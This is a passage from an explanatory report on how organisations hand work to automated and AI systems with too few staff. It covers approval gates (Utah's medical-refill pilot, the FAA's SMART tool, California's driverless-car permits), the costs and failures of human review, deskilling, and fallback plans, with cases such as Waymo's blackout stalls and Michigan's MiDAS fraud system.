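No group of Doctronic's medicines appears to have left full review. The contract sets out the phases but can't show whether any group has moved between them. In April the state said the whole pilot was still in its first phase. In July doctors were still reviewing every order, although the company expected to switch to fully automated refills soon, according to ABC News. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy names no group that has advanced, even in the version of its Q&A covering the October pilots. Doctronic's initial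 12 months were due to end that October, and any extension needed a new decision from the office.

The strongest evidence that Utah's gate works is that the AI still had not received the authority to act alone, even though the company wanted to move on and the state wanted to ease a shortage. The pilot saves doctors little time while they review everything, which will add to the pressure on the office to approve the next phase.

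### SMART, the FAA's flight-planning tool

The FAA moved much faster with an AI tool called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART). Limited use began on 21 September 2026 in the airspace around Washington's three main airports. SMART combines about 200 streams of data on weather, traffic, flight paths and controller staffing to predict congestion and suggest better routes. The company Air Space Intelligence built it under a 12-year contract worth about $875 million.

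According to AVweb, FAA specialists in Washington study the output and send recommendations to a national command centre in Virginia. The command centre passes them to individual air traffic facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

At the launch, transportation secretary Sean Duffy promised to "slow roll" the tool and said passengers might not notice a difference by Christmas, as FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reported. The FAA had planned a 90-day validation period ending on 20 December. On 10 November, day 50 of that period, it expanded SMART to all 22 air route traffic control centres, which manage flights between airports across the country.

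The FAA said that day that SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is between three and four flights a day, and about 30 hours of flying time. The savings are a reasonable sign that the tool can be useful, but they don't show how many suggestions managers rejected, whether any of those would have caused trouble, or how often a new route turned out worse than the old one. An evaluator would want that information before the FAA adds 21 more centres.

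#### The objections

More than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA on 9 October to suspend SMART until it had answered questions about testing and oversight. They said several sources had told them that front-line safety staff learned about the launch only days ahead or not at all. The following week, most of the Democrats on the House transportation committee asked Congress's audit office to examine how the FAA was handling safety risks and identify the measures it was using to judge the tool. They worried that the tool could interfere with experienced controllers' decisions or invent safety-critical information, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*.

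After the expansion, 24 House Democrats wrote again to ask what data had justified it and what would happen if the software went down. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against FAA employees who had questioned the pace (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*). Retaliation, if it occurred, would weaken any gate the FAA did have, because an evaluation depends on staff being willing to report bad results.

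The FAA says SMART leaves controllers' procedures unchanged. Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the committee, replied that if this were true, "key aviation labor groups" should be saying the same, but he was hearing the opposite. This is a politician's summary of the unions' position, so it shows that they disagree with the FAA but gives little indication of why.

#### The FAA's case

Bryan Bedford, who runs the FAA, defended the expansion at a House hearing on 1 December. He said that SMART is separate from the systems controllers use in towers and en route centres, and that controllers keep their authority over aircraft separation. According to Bedford, the agency expanded SMART because airlines and other users wanted to try it on routes outside the capital region. He described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National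 to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find a way around it.

The FAA's argument about harm is fairly strong. A bad suggestion has to get past a specialist, the command centre and a local manager before it affects a flight, and a controller still keeps that flight clear of other aircraft. SMART therefore belongs at the lowest of the four degrees of transfer, where the system only advises. When a telecommunications failure stopped flights nationwide three days after the expansion, the FAA ruled out SMART as a cause, noting that the tool doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

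Advice can still affect safety indirectly. A new route moves an aircraft from one controller's airspace to another's. If the software misjudged a storm and planners trusted it, they could send dozens of flights towards a facility already short of staff. Controllers there would still keep the aircraft apart, but each would have more of them to watch.

The users' requests show that they want the tool, but not that it is ready. Airlines gain most of the fuel savings, while controllers would deal with much of any extra workload. Fifty autumn days around Washington can't show how SMART handles snow in Denver, which is a better argument for expanding early, but the FAA could have collected that evidence by running the tool in shadow mode at the other centres.

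At the hearing, Representative Hank Johnson pressed Bedford for the benchmarks that would show SMART was ready to expand. According to MeriTalk, Bedford answered that the FAA had embedded a safety officer in the effort and that the tool was separate from controllers' systems, but he named no specific benchmarks. The FAA may have unpublished ones, though Bedford could easily have named one at the hearing. A safety officer can stop an expansion that looks dangerous, but without a benchmark she would have to rely on her own judgement against the wishes of the agency's leaders.

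### California's permits for driverless cars

In California, regulators decide when a driverless car company may move to the next stage. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deploying the cars to the public. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. A company has to apply for each step, and a contract or a staff shortage does not entitle it to move on.

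The department can also move a company back to an earlier stage. In October 2023 it suspended the permits that allowed Cruise, a robotaxi company, to run cars without drivers, after one of the cars dragged an injured pedestrian. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver. Because the permits were separate, the department could suspend the most dangerous activity without stopping all testing.

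Utah's AI office has a similar power over Doctronic, but it also has a statutory duty to foster innovation, and it negotiates the terms of each pilot with the company. The FAA is further from the California model, since it bought SMART, runs it, and decides when to expand it. With an outside regulator, the organisation hoping to save money or staff doesn't decide whether the system has passed. The test may still not be strict, because a regulator can grant a permit on weak evidence, and a safety driver who takes over too late can make the car's record misleading.

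### A gate or a timetable

The simplest way to tell a gate from a timetable is to ask, before the next stage is due, what result would stop the system from advancing. A gate has a written answer, such as a fifth missed emergency or an agreement rate below 95%. If the only answer is a date or a number of cases, the system will advance regardless of how it performs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy promises that pilots will advance "on evidence, not on schedule", and its newer agreements come closer to meeting that promise than Doctronic's original contract did.

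Dates are still useful for setting minimum periods. The FAA's 90 days could have ensured that SMART ran in some winter weather before its use spread. A minimum period works only if good early results can't shorten it, and a system that completes one still has to pass its tests.

An organisation also needs enough staff to cover the work if the system fails a gate. Suppose the invented line expects its AI system to pass in June and lets ten call-takers leave in May. If June's results are poor, the manager can either hold the system back and leave calls unanswered or find a reason to pass it, and she will probably pass it. The centre should keep those ten posts in its budget until the system has passed, even though that delays the savings.

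## Supervising the system with too few people

A system that has passed its gate will still make mistakes, so people have to keep checking its work. These people usually come from the team that was already too small. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in live use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate them.

### What each form of supervision costs

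Staff can approve every case before the system acts, check a random sample afterwards, check the cases most likely to be wrong, respond to alarms, or step in when someone asks for a person. These methods take very different amounts of staff time. In the invented call-line example, the AI system handles 1,500 calls a day and misses 0.6 emergencies among them. Suppose each check takes three minutes and the checker recognises every missed emergency.

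| Form of supervision | Staff time a day | Missed emergencies that staff would meet |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every call | 75 hours | All of them, before the call ends |
| Checking a random 5% | 3.75 hours | One in 20, after the call |
| Checking a targeted 5% | 3.75 hours | Half, after the call |
| Answering alarms | 2.2 hours, with someone always free | 70%, during the call |
| Stepping in on request | Depends on how many callers ask | Only those where the caller asks |

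(The shares for targeted checks and alarms are as invented as the rest of the example.)

Approving all 1,500 calls would take 75 hours a day, or more than nine eight-hour shifts. If call-takers need four minutes to handle a call without the software, all the calls would take them 100 hours, so the software would save only a quarter of the work. Full approval is practical mainly at the start, when the system handles a tenth of the calls and checking them would take 7.5 hours.

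Reviewing a random 5% of calls takes about half a shift, but it finds rare errors slowly. Reviewers would take about 33 days on average to find their first missed emergency, and by then the system would have missed about 20. There is a 1 in 20 chance that it would take them 100 days or more. To cut the average to a week, the centre would have to check about 24% of calls, which takes nearly 18 hours a day. Random checks work better for common errors. If the system gave the wrong opening hours in 5% of calls, the same 5% sample would find three or four cases every day.

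With targeted checks, reviewers work the same 3.75 hours but listen to calls where a miss is more likely. The centre could choose calls that the software scored just below its escalation threshold, calls that ended abruptly, and calls from people who dialled 911 a few hours later. If the chosen 75 calls contain half of the missed emergencies, reviewers will come across the first one after 3.3 days on average, by which time the system will have missed about two emergencies.

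That tenfold improvement depends on choosing the right calls. A system that confidently mistakes a stroke for drunkenness will give the call a low score, so reviewers who choose calls by score will skip it. The centre should therefore keep some random checks, even though they are slow. Suppose it splits its review time evenly between targeted and random checks, and the targeted checks find 40% of the misses. The random checks would then take about 110 days on average to find one of the remaining misses.

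Alarms let a person join the call before the caller hangs up. If an alarm catches 70% of the misses but also goes off in 3% of ordinary calls, staff will answer about 44 false alarms a day, or more than 100 for each real one. Answering them takes little time, but somebody has to be free at every hour. In a centre like Hartford's, where one specialist sometimes works alone, an alarm could go off while she is on a 911 call. Sharma and Pursiainen also warn that a continuous stream of alerts can overwhelm operators and slow their response.

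Having staff step in when callers ask for help takes little staff time, but it depends on callers knowing that they need it. Someone who asks about a faulty boiler and mentions a headache may not suspect carbon monoxide, and so may not ask for help.

Two systems with almost the same accuracy can need very different amounts of supervision, and a buyer who asks only about accuracy won't discover the difference. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases but 29.6% of the second's, probably because the second was better at indicating which of its answers were doubtful. At 1,500 calls a day, the first system would need 144 more calls reviewed, or about seven more hours of checking.

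The figure of three minutes a call also leaves out much of a supervisor's work. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced programmers supervise AI coding agents on their own projects. Besides reviewing the results, the programmers had to plan the work, monitor it, wait, correct the agent, fix some things by hand and update the instructions they reuse. Similarly, a dispatcher who discovers a missed emergency has to ring the caller back, report the fault and later check the repair.

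Park and colleagues analysed online discussions in which some programmers gave part of the supervision to other AI agents. Any organisation short of staff will be tempted to do the same. A second system could raise alarms cheaply, but it may overlook the same calls as the first, especially if both use the same underlying model.

### Why people supervise machines poorly

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over may demand more skill than the routine work did, but automation removes the practice that maintained that skill, and supervisors get less practice as the machine becomes more reliable.

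Monitoring is hard in itself because people become more likely to miss signals as the signals get rarer and the watch gets longer, according to the attention research summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). On the hypothetical phone line, someone checking calls at random would listen to about 2,500 for each missed emergency.

Automation bias adds to this. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem that the machine did not flag. Omissions matter more on the call line, because once the software has treated a call as routine, the reviewer expects it to be routine and may hear it that way.

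### Experiments on people checking AI output

Recent experiments have measured how often people miss such errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six small programming tasks and an AI coding agent. The agent produced correct code in two tasks, code that visibly failed a check in two, and code that passed the check despite a hidden defect in the other two. Participants knew the check covered only basic functions.

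Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code four or five out of five. A supervisor's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the work is correct. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, though these groups had only seven and six people. Participants who often delegated to AI agents did no better than the others.

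If reviewers on the invented line also recognised only 39% of the missed emergencies they heard, they would take about 85 days to find the first one in the random 5% sample, and the system would have missed about 50 by then. Recognising that a caller is in danger may be easier than finding a bug, so this only illustrates how much the reviewers' error rate matters.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the true drop could be much smaller.

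Feedback may have helped more. Halfway through, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. The share of hidden defects participants fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. But everyone received the feedback, so practice alone could explain the rise.

Participants who fixed a defect also spent longer on the task, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, and spent more of that time not typing. They presumably used some of the extra time to make the repair, but the pauses are consistent with stopping to read and think. A manager who judges reviewers by their clicks or by the number of cases they clear could easily reward the careless ones.

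The effort of correcting errors can also discourage checking. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 American adults to check carbon dioxide figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. They randomly varied whether participants had to supply a correction when they flagged an error, whether the first three suggestions were right, and whether good work earned a bonus. People who had to supply corrections accepted more wrong suggestions. The bonus had no consistent effect. A call centre could apply this finding at little expense by letting a reviewer flag a doubtful call with one click and having someone else fill in the form.

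Participants' attitude to AI was the best predictor of their performance, with sceptics catching more errors. Participants weren't assigned to be sceptical, so this doesn't show that making staff distrust a system would improve their checking. It is still a reason to include sceptics among the reviewers.

Health professionals make similar mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were with no advice. Experience seems to protect against this. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents on written breast-imaging cases, and the odds of automation bias were about 90% lower among the more senior residents. The estimate is very uncertain because the group was so small, but if it is roughly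 right, a centre that loses its experienced staff loses the people most likely to catch the AI's errors.

Laboratory results may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. The four without it all used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and similar studies that did detect the bias found much weaker evidence of it. Many of the others used online workers, who earn more by hurrying and have no stake in the answer. This is encouraging for experienced dispatchers, but those with a queue of callers also have a reason to hurry. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on an AI system's suggestions when they had little time to decide.

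One remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* reviews research that found this reduces over-reliance. On the call line, reviewers could listen to a recording and judge how urgent the call was before seeing what the software did. The centre would have to mix in calls that the software had escalated, because otherwise reviewers would know that the software had treated every call as routine.

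Explanations from the AI are a less dependable remedy for over-reliance. They help when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone, but they can also make people trust a wrong answer more. Early experience with a system also strongly shapes how people use it later, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If a system happens to make no mistakes in its first week, staff may learn to stop looking for them.

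### Whether staff lose their skills

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken the skills of people who use it comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

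The doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% in 795 examinations to 22.4% in 648 later ones, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when the software was off. The study can't establish this because it compared two periods with different patients. Those in the second period were slightly younger and more often male, which the analysis accounted for. Poland had also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed appointments for people on waiting lists. The study included 795 examinations at the four centres from before the software arrived and 1,382 from afterwards, including those done with AI.

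The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that withdrawal time could significantly affect the detection rate. Another result suggests that something besides skill had changed. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, fewer than they had found unaided a few months earlier, although the difference could be chance. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed, so there is little evidence that the decline harmed patients.

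*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct study of skill loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, has since tested for it differently, following 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. Among experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first, though some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase.

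Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors still had the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. That would help a hospital that retires its software gradually, but a breakdown is more like the Polish case because people were relying on the software the day before.

### What supervisors need before the handover

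Supervisors need to practise on the system's own failures before they have to spot them in live work. They can get these failures from shadow mode. In the call-line example, a 90-day trial would produce about 54 missed emergencies, and new reviewers could listen to these mixed in with ordinary calls until they recognised most of them. Sharma and Pursiainen likewise call for substantial investment in simulations and exercises, particularly for crises, when stress and too much information impair people's judgement.

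The practice should continue after the launch. If the centre adds a recording of one old missed emergency to the review pile each day, reviewers will see real examples far more often than the system produces them, and the manager will learn what share they catch. Staff must know that the centre does this, and the recordings must stay out of the live queue, where one could lead to an ambulance going to a house that doesn't need it.

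Bossola, chief technology officer of the software security company Meterian, argues that any plan counting the hours AI saves must also count the hours people spend verifying its work. He cites a 2025 Local Government Association survey in which 52% of responding English councils named staff capacity as a barrier to using AI. Only a third of councils replied, so the share among all councils could be quite different.

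He recommends that a manager give the usual reviewer's stand-in an AI summary with a plausible detail missing, then see whether that person can find the original record, has permission to stop the system and can reach the supplier. If the checking takes longer than the team can spare, the organisation should narrow the system's role. This advice seems right, and the exercise works best before the launch, when nobody yet depends on the time saved.

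The person on duty also needs authority to stop the system without first finding a manager. This authority does little good if using it counts against her, because supervisors judged by calls per hour will learn to let doubtful cases through. A centre can leave reviewers out of its speed targets and accept mistaken stops as a normal part of the work, but it still needs people to take the calls when she stops the system.

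Staff need to be told about a system before they can practise on it. In a letter reported by FedScoop, lawmakers complained that some aviation staff got only a few days' notice of the FAA's SMART tool and so had no time to learn how it worked.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The consequences were much worse when Boeing left an automated function called MCAS out of the pilots' manual for its 737 MAX airliner. MCAS, which was conventional software rather than AI, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing expected MCAS to operate rarely and assumed that pilots would treat a malfunction as a familiar fault in the motor that adjusts the tail.

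In October 2018, a false sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The pilots didn't work out what was pushing the nose down, and everyone on board died. A different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft on its previous flight. They switched off the stabilizer trim motor and landed safely, but that remedy depended on a crew recognizing the fault in time without knowing its cause.

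Pilots learned about MCAS after that crash, but in March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, again killing everyone on board. Its crew did switch off the motor, but couldn't adjust the tail by hand at the speed they were flying. Reading about MCAS hadn't given them practice in handling its failure. Training alone also couldn't fix the design flaw that let a single faulty sensor set off the software.

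### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. These include AI that sorts emergency calls or sets dispatch priorities, and safety components in road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output.

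Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor how the system works, and suspend its use if the system may present a serious risk. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before putting a high-risk system into use at work, though the article sets no notice period.

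These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, including emergency calls, and the later one for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Neither article sets a number of supervisors or a minimum time for each check. A centre with one dispatcher on the night shift could name her as the person overseeing the AI system. But she might not have the "necessary support" if nobody else could answer 911 while she listened to the system's calls.

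## Taking the work back when the system fails

A dispatcher who stops the system needs a *fallback*, which can be the previous version of the software, a simpler system, the centre's own staff, or a safe stop, which halts the work in a state that harms nobody. All four take preparation, and none covers every failure.

### The four fallbacks

| Fallback | What it needs beforehand | What it does not cover |
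|---|---|---|
| Previous version (a *rollback*) | A stored copy with its old settings, which the supplier has agreed to keep usable | Faults that both versions share, or an outage at the supplier |
| Simpler system | Up-to-date rules and phone numbers | Cases that need judgement, or bad data that both systems use |
| Staff | Enough people with recent practice, working logins and a record of what the software has done | More work than they have time for |
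| Safe stop | A harmless state, and a way to reach it without the AI | Work that can't wait |

Rolling back to an earlier version is usually the fastest option, but it helps only when an update caused the fault. An older version of the Toronto kidney model, for instance, would presumably have failed on the clinic's image files too.

On a call line, the simpler system might be a phone menu, or Craighead County's short list of words that send a caller to a dispatcher. Somebody has to keep it up to date, because a menu last edited two years ago may send callers to an office that has closed.

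People can deal with failures that nobody foresaw, as long as they still practise the job. A safe stop works for tasks that can wait, such as accusing benefits claimants of fraud, but not for answering emergency calls.

A fallback can also fail at the same time as the AI system. A telecommunications fault that cuts off the software may also cut off the dispatchers' phones. A centre should work out what could disable both and arrange one fallback that would still work, such as a neighbouring centre that can take its calls.

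### What the remaining staff could handle

In the call-line example, staff need 100 hours to handle the day's 1,500 calls at four minutes each. If each person has six productive hours in a shift, the centre needed 17 people a day before the handover. If it now has five, they have 30 hours between them when the system goes down, enough for 450 calls, or 30% of the load.

The other 1,050 callers get no answer. If staff take calls as they come, about 21 of those callers have an emergency. Some will dial 911 instead, so fewer than 21 may come to harm. But the working system misses only 0.6 emergencies a day, so a one-day outage leaves as many emergencies unanswered as the system normally misses in 35 days.

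One such day a year would add about a tenth to the 219 emergencies that the system misses anyway, and a month would add about 630. A centre that discovers a dangerous fault may need to withdraw the system for weeks while it finds the cause and tests a repair.

Combining two fallbacks helps. Suppose a recorded message asks whether anyone is hurt or in danger, and callers who say yes go to the front of the queue. If 250 callers say yes, including 27 of the 30 with emergencies, the five staff can answer all of them and still have time for 200 other calls. Two or three emergencies a day would then go unanswered instead of 21. (These figures are invented too, and some callers with noisy neighbours would learn to say yes.)

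The centre saved money by cutting its staff from 17 people a day to five, but the 12 people it cut were also its fallback. Planners cannot count those wages as savings and also rely on the same people for a "return to manual operation" in a crisis. The centre could not train replacements in time either.

### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its job cuts before the affected staff had left. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reported that in July 2025 the bank told the Finance Sector Union it would cut 90 roles, 45 of which it planned to replace with an AI voice bot on its customer inquiry line. Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* reported that the bot had supposedly reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union said in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* that calls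 were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. It took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission.

The bank reversed the job cuts in August. Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error* quotes its statement that the initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The roles were not redundant. The bank apologised to the workers and let them stay, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payment.

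The statement doesn't say that the bot failed. Both accounts of the calls could be true, since a bot can take 2,000 calls a week while the total grows by more than that. But 2,000 calls a week was a weak reason for cutting 45 jobs. That is about nine calls per person per working day, which would fill a shift only if each call took most of an hour. The bank may have expected the bot to take many more calls later. If so, it could have waited to see whether that happened.

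The bank could easily reverse the decision because the workers were still there and made up only 45 of its 2,400 contact-centre staff. A few months later, it might have had to recruit and train replacements while the queue grew.

### What reserves and drills cost

Keeping all 12 people on the invented line with nothing to do would take 96 paid hours a day and eliminate the saving. Keeping four would take 32 hours, a third of the saving, and raise the number of calls staff could answer from 450 to 810.

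A reserve is cheaper if its members do useful work that can wait. They could check recordings of the system's calls, ring back callers or train recruits, and drop those tasks when the system fails. The centre needs people to do the checking anyway. Each of them should also take live calls regularly, because people who never do the job may lose the skill.

Drills cost much less than a reserve. If the centre switches the system off for an hour, about 63 calls arrive, which take a little over four hours of staff time to handle. That requires about six people once breaks and other duties are included, so a monthly drill would use roughly 70 paid hours a year. A centre with only one or two people on duty would have to bring in others for the hour. If it can't find them for a planned drill, it is unlikely to find them when the system fails at midnight.

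A drill can expose expired logins and wrong phone numbers, but an hour-long drill on a quiet morning doesn't test whether staff could cope with a storm. During a drill, the centre should keep the system ready to take calls again if the queue gets too long.

### When every car needs an answer at once

A reserve that is large enough on an average day can be far too small when one event affects every case. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to the company's remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go.

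The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gave a fuller account of the harm after a public hearing in March 2026. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The surge also made Waymo slower to answer the hotline that first responders needed to get the cars moved.

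Two fallbacks, asking remote staff for help and stopping the car, failed together. The staff had too many questions to answer, and a car that stops to wait for an answer is not safe if it is blocking a fire engine.

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, if each car sends a question every two hours and an answer takes 30 seconds, about four people can keep up. If a blackout makes each car send one every five minutes, the company needs 100 people. Keeping that many on standby would be impractical, so the company has to reduce the number of questions or make waiting less harmful, for example by having cars pull over before they send a question.

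Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of human checks its cars request. It said that the checks dated from its cautious early deployment, and that it was giving the cars information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. It has also told the city that it now has a system for handling the most urgent problems first. These changes seem sensible, but because the update removes some human checks, it needs testing in simulated blackouts as large as the real one. At the hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars or to say when it would increase its capacity, so outsiders can't judge how it would cope with a different kind of citywide failure.

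### Michigan's fraud system

Waymo could see within hours that its cars were stalling, but a system that makes bad administrative decisions can run for much longer. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decide by itself whether people had claimed unemployment benefits fraudulently. MiDAS followed programmed rules and was not AI in the current sense. A person found guilty typically had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, and the agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

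The agency had already lost many of the people who might have checked the findings. In 2012, the state announced that it would lay off up to 404 of the agency's about 1,200 workers, according to WNMU-FM's *Michigan unemployment workers to be laid off* (2012). Staff were already struggling then, and Michigan Public (2012) relayed a report that the agency had answered fewer than 10% of more than a million calls in August.

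Accounts differ on the reason for the layoffs. Charette, in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, describes cutting over 400 workers as one of the project's aims. CNNMoney's *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers* (2012) reported that the state blamed a fall in federal funding as the economy recovered. Managers may well have had both reasons in mind. Either way, the agency gave the software its authority a year after cutting a third of its staff.

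### Noticing the fault and deciding to stop

Withdrawing a system starts with noticing that something is wrong. In Michigan, the number of fraud cases rose from 7,164 in 2013 to 23,385 in 2014, according to Bridge Magazine. The increase could have meant that the software was catching more fraud or making more false accusations, and reviewing a small random sample of cases would have shown which. The agency later reversed 85% of the findings that the computer had made alone, so a reviewer who checked 20 of those at random would have expected to overturn 17.

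Steve Gray, a University of Michigan law professor, told Bridge Magazine that agency staff had warned him in 2014 about the computer's decisions but were making no progress with their own managers. Money from fraud findings and fines may have made the warnings easier to ignore. Charette reports that the agency's funds from these sources grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in a little over a year.

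A withdrawal plan should specify who may stop the system and which results require them to do so. On a call line, the person on duty must be allowed to stop it. For an agency that sends out fraud notices, a day's delay matters less, but someone whose budget doesn't depend on the notices should still make the decision. Michigan ended its automatic fraud decisions about 22 months after they began, under pressure from the federal government, lawyers and the public.

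### Making the switch

Once somebody decides to stop the system, control has to pass to the fallback without a gap. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), gives guidance on this for any controller outside the AI system, whether a person or another machine.

TS 8200 asks designers to consider exactly when a controller can take over. Ideally, the transfer should be reasonably quick and simple, with little interruption to either side. Designers should also weigh its cost and reduce the uncertainty it creates for the system and for whoever takes over. The specification includes ways to test whether control works and separate requirements for systems that keep learning in use.

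On the invented line, a dispatcher who took over halfway through a call might not know what the caller had already said, and the software might still text the caller a link. The centre could first stop sending new calls to the software, then transfer the calls in progress with a short transcript, and finally block the software's account so it can't send anything else. Staff would also need a list of the cases the software left unfinished.

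"Reasonable" is vague, so each organisation has to set a specific time limit. A dispatcher may need to take over a call within seconds, whereas a benefits agency could take a day. Sharma and Pursiainen draw a stricter rule from TS 8200 and related work. They would accept more autonomy in critical infrastructure only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time.

### Clearing the backlog

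Work that arrived during the failure still needs doing. Suppose the 1,050 unanswered callers on the invented line all left messages, and the centre brought back its full team of 17, who have 102 productive hours a day for 100 hours of new calls. The two spare hours would be enough to clear 30 messages a day, so clearing one day's backlog would take 35 days. A team of 20 would clear it in less than four. A centre should handle the messages in order of urgency, since the caller who has waited longest may only have a routine question, such as one about a towed car.

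Michigan's backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). That August, the agency said it was taking 8,500 cases back from the judges for its own staff to review. By late September, staff had reviewed 7,328 and upheld the fraud finding in 582, or 8% (FOX 17, 2015). The agency evidently could review thousands of cases quickly once it chose to.

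### Repairing decisions already made

Switching off a system doesn't undo its past decisions. The organisation has to find everyone affected, which requires a record of each decision, the data used and the version of the software that made it. The organisation should also suspend any penalties while it reviews the decisions.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency took until August 2017 to finish its review and reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

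| How the agency had reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

That is about 44,000 wrong findings. The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier internal review of more than 20,000 computer-only cases. *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (Open Minds, 2017) reports a similar figure from the state auditor, who found that fraud findings survived only 8% of appeals. But people who appeal are more likely to have a good case, so the completed review is the better guide to the system as a whole. The agency added that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. The 85% therefore measures false accusations of fraud, and some of those people may still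 have owed money back.

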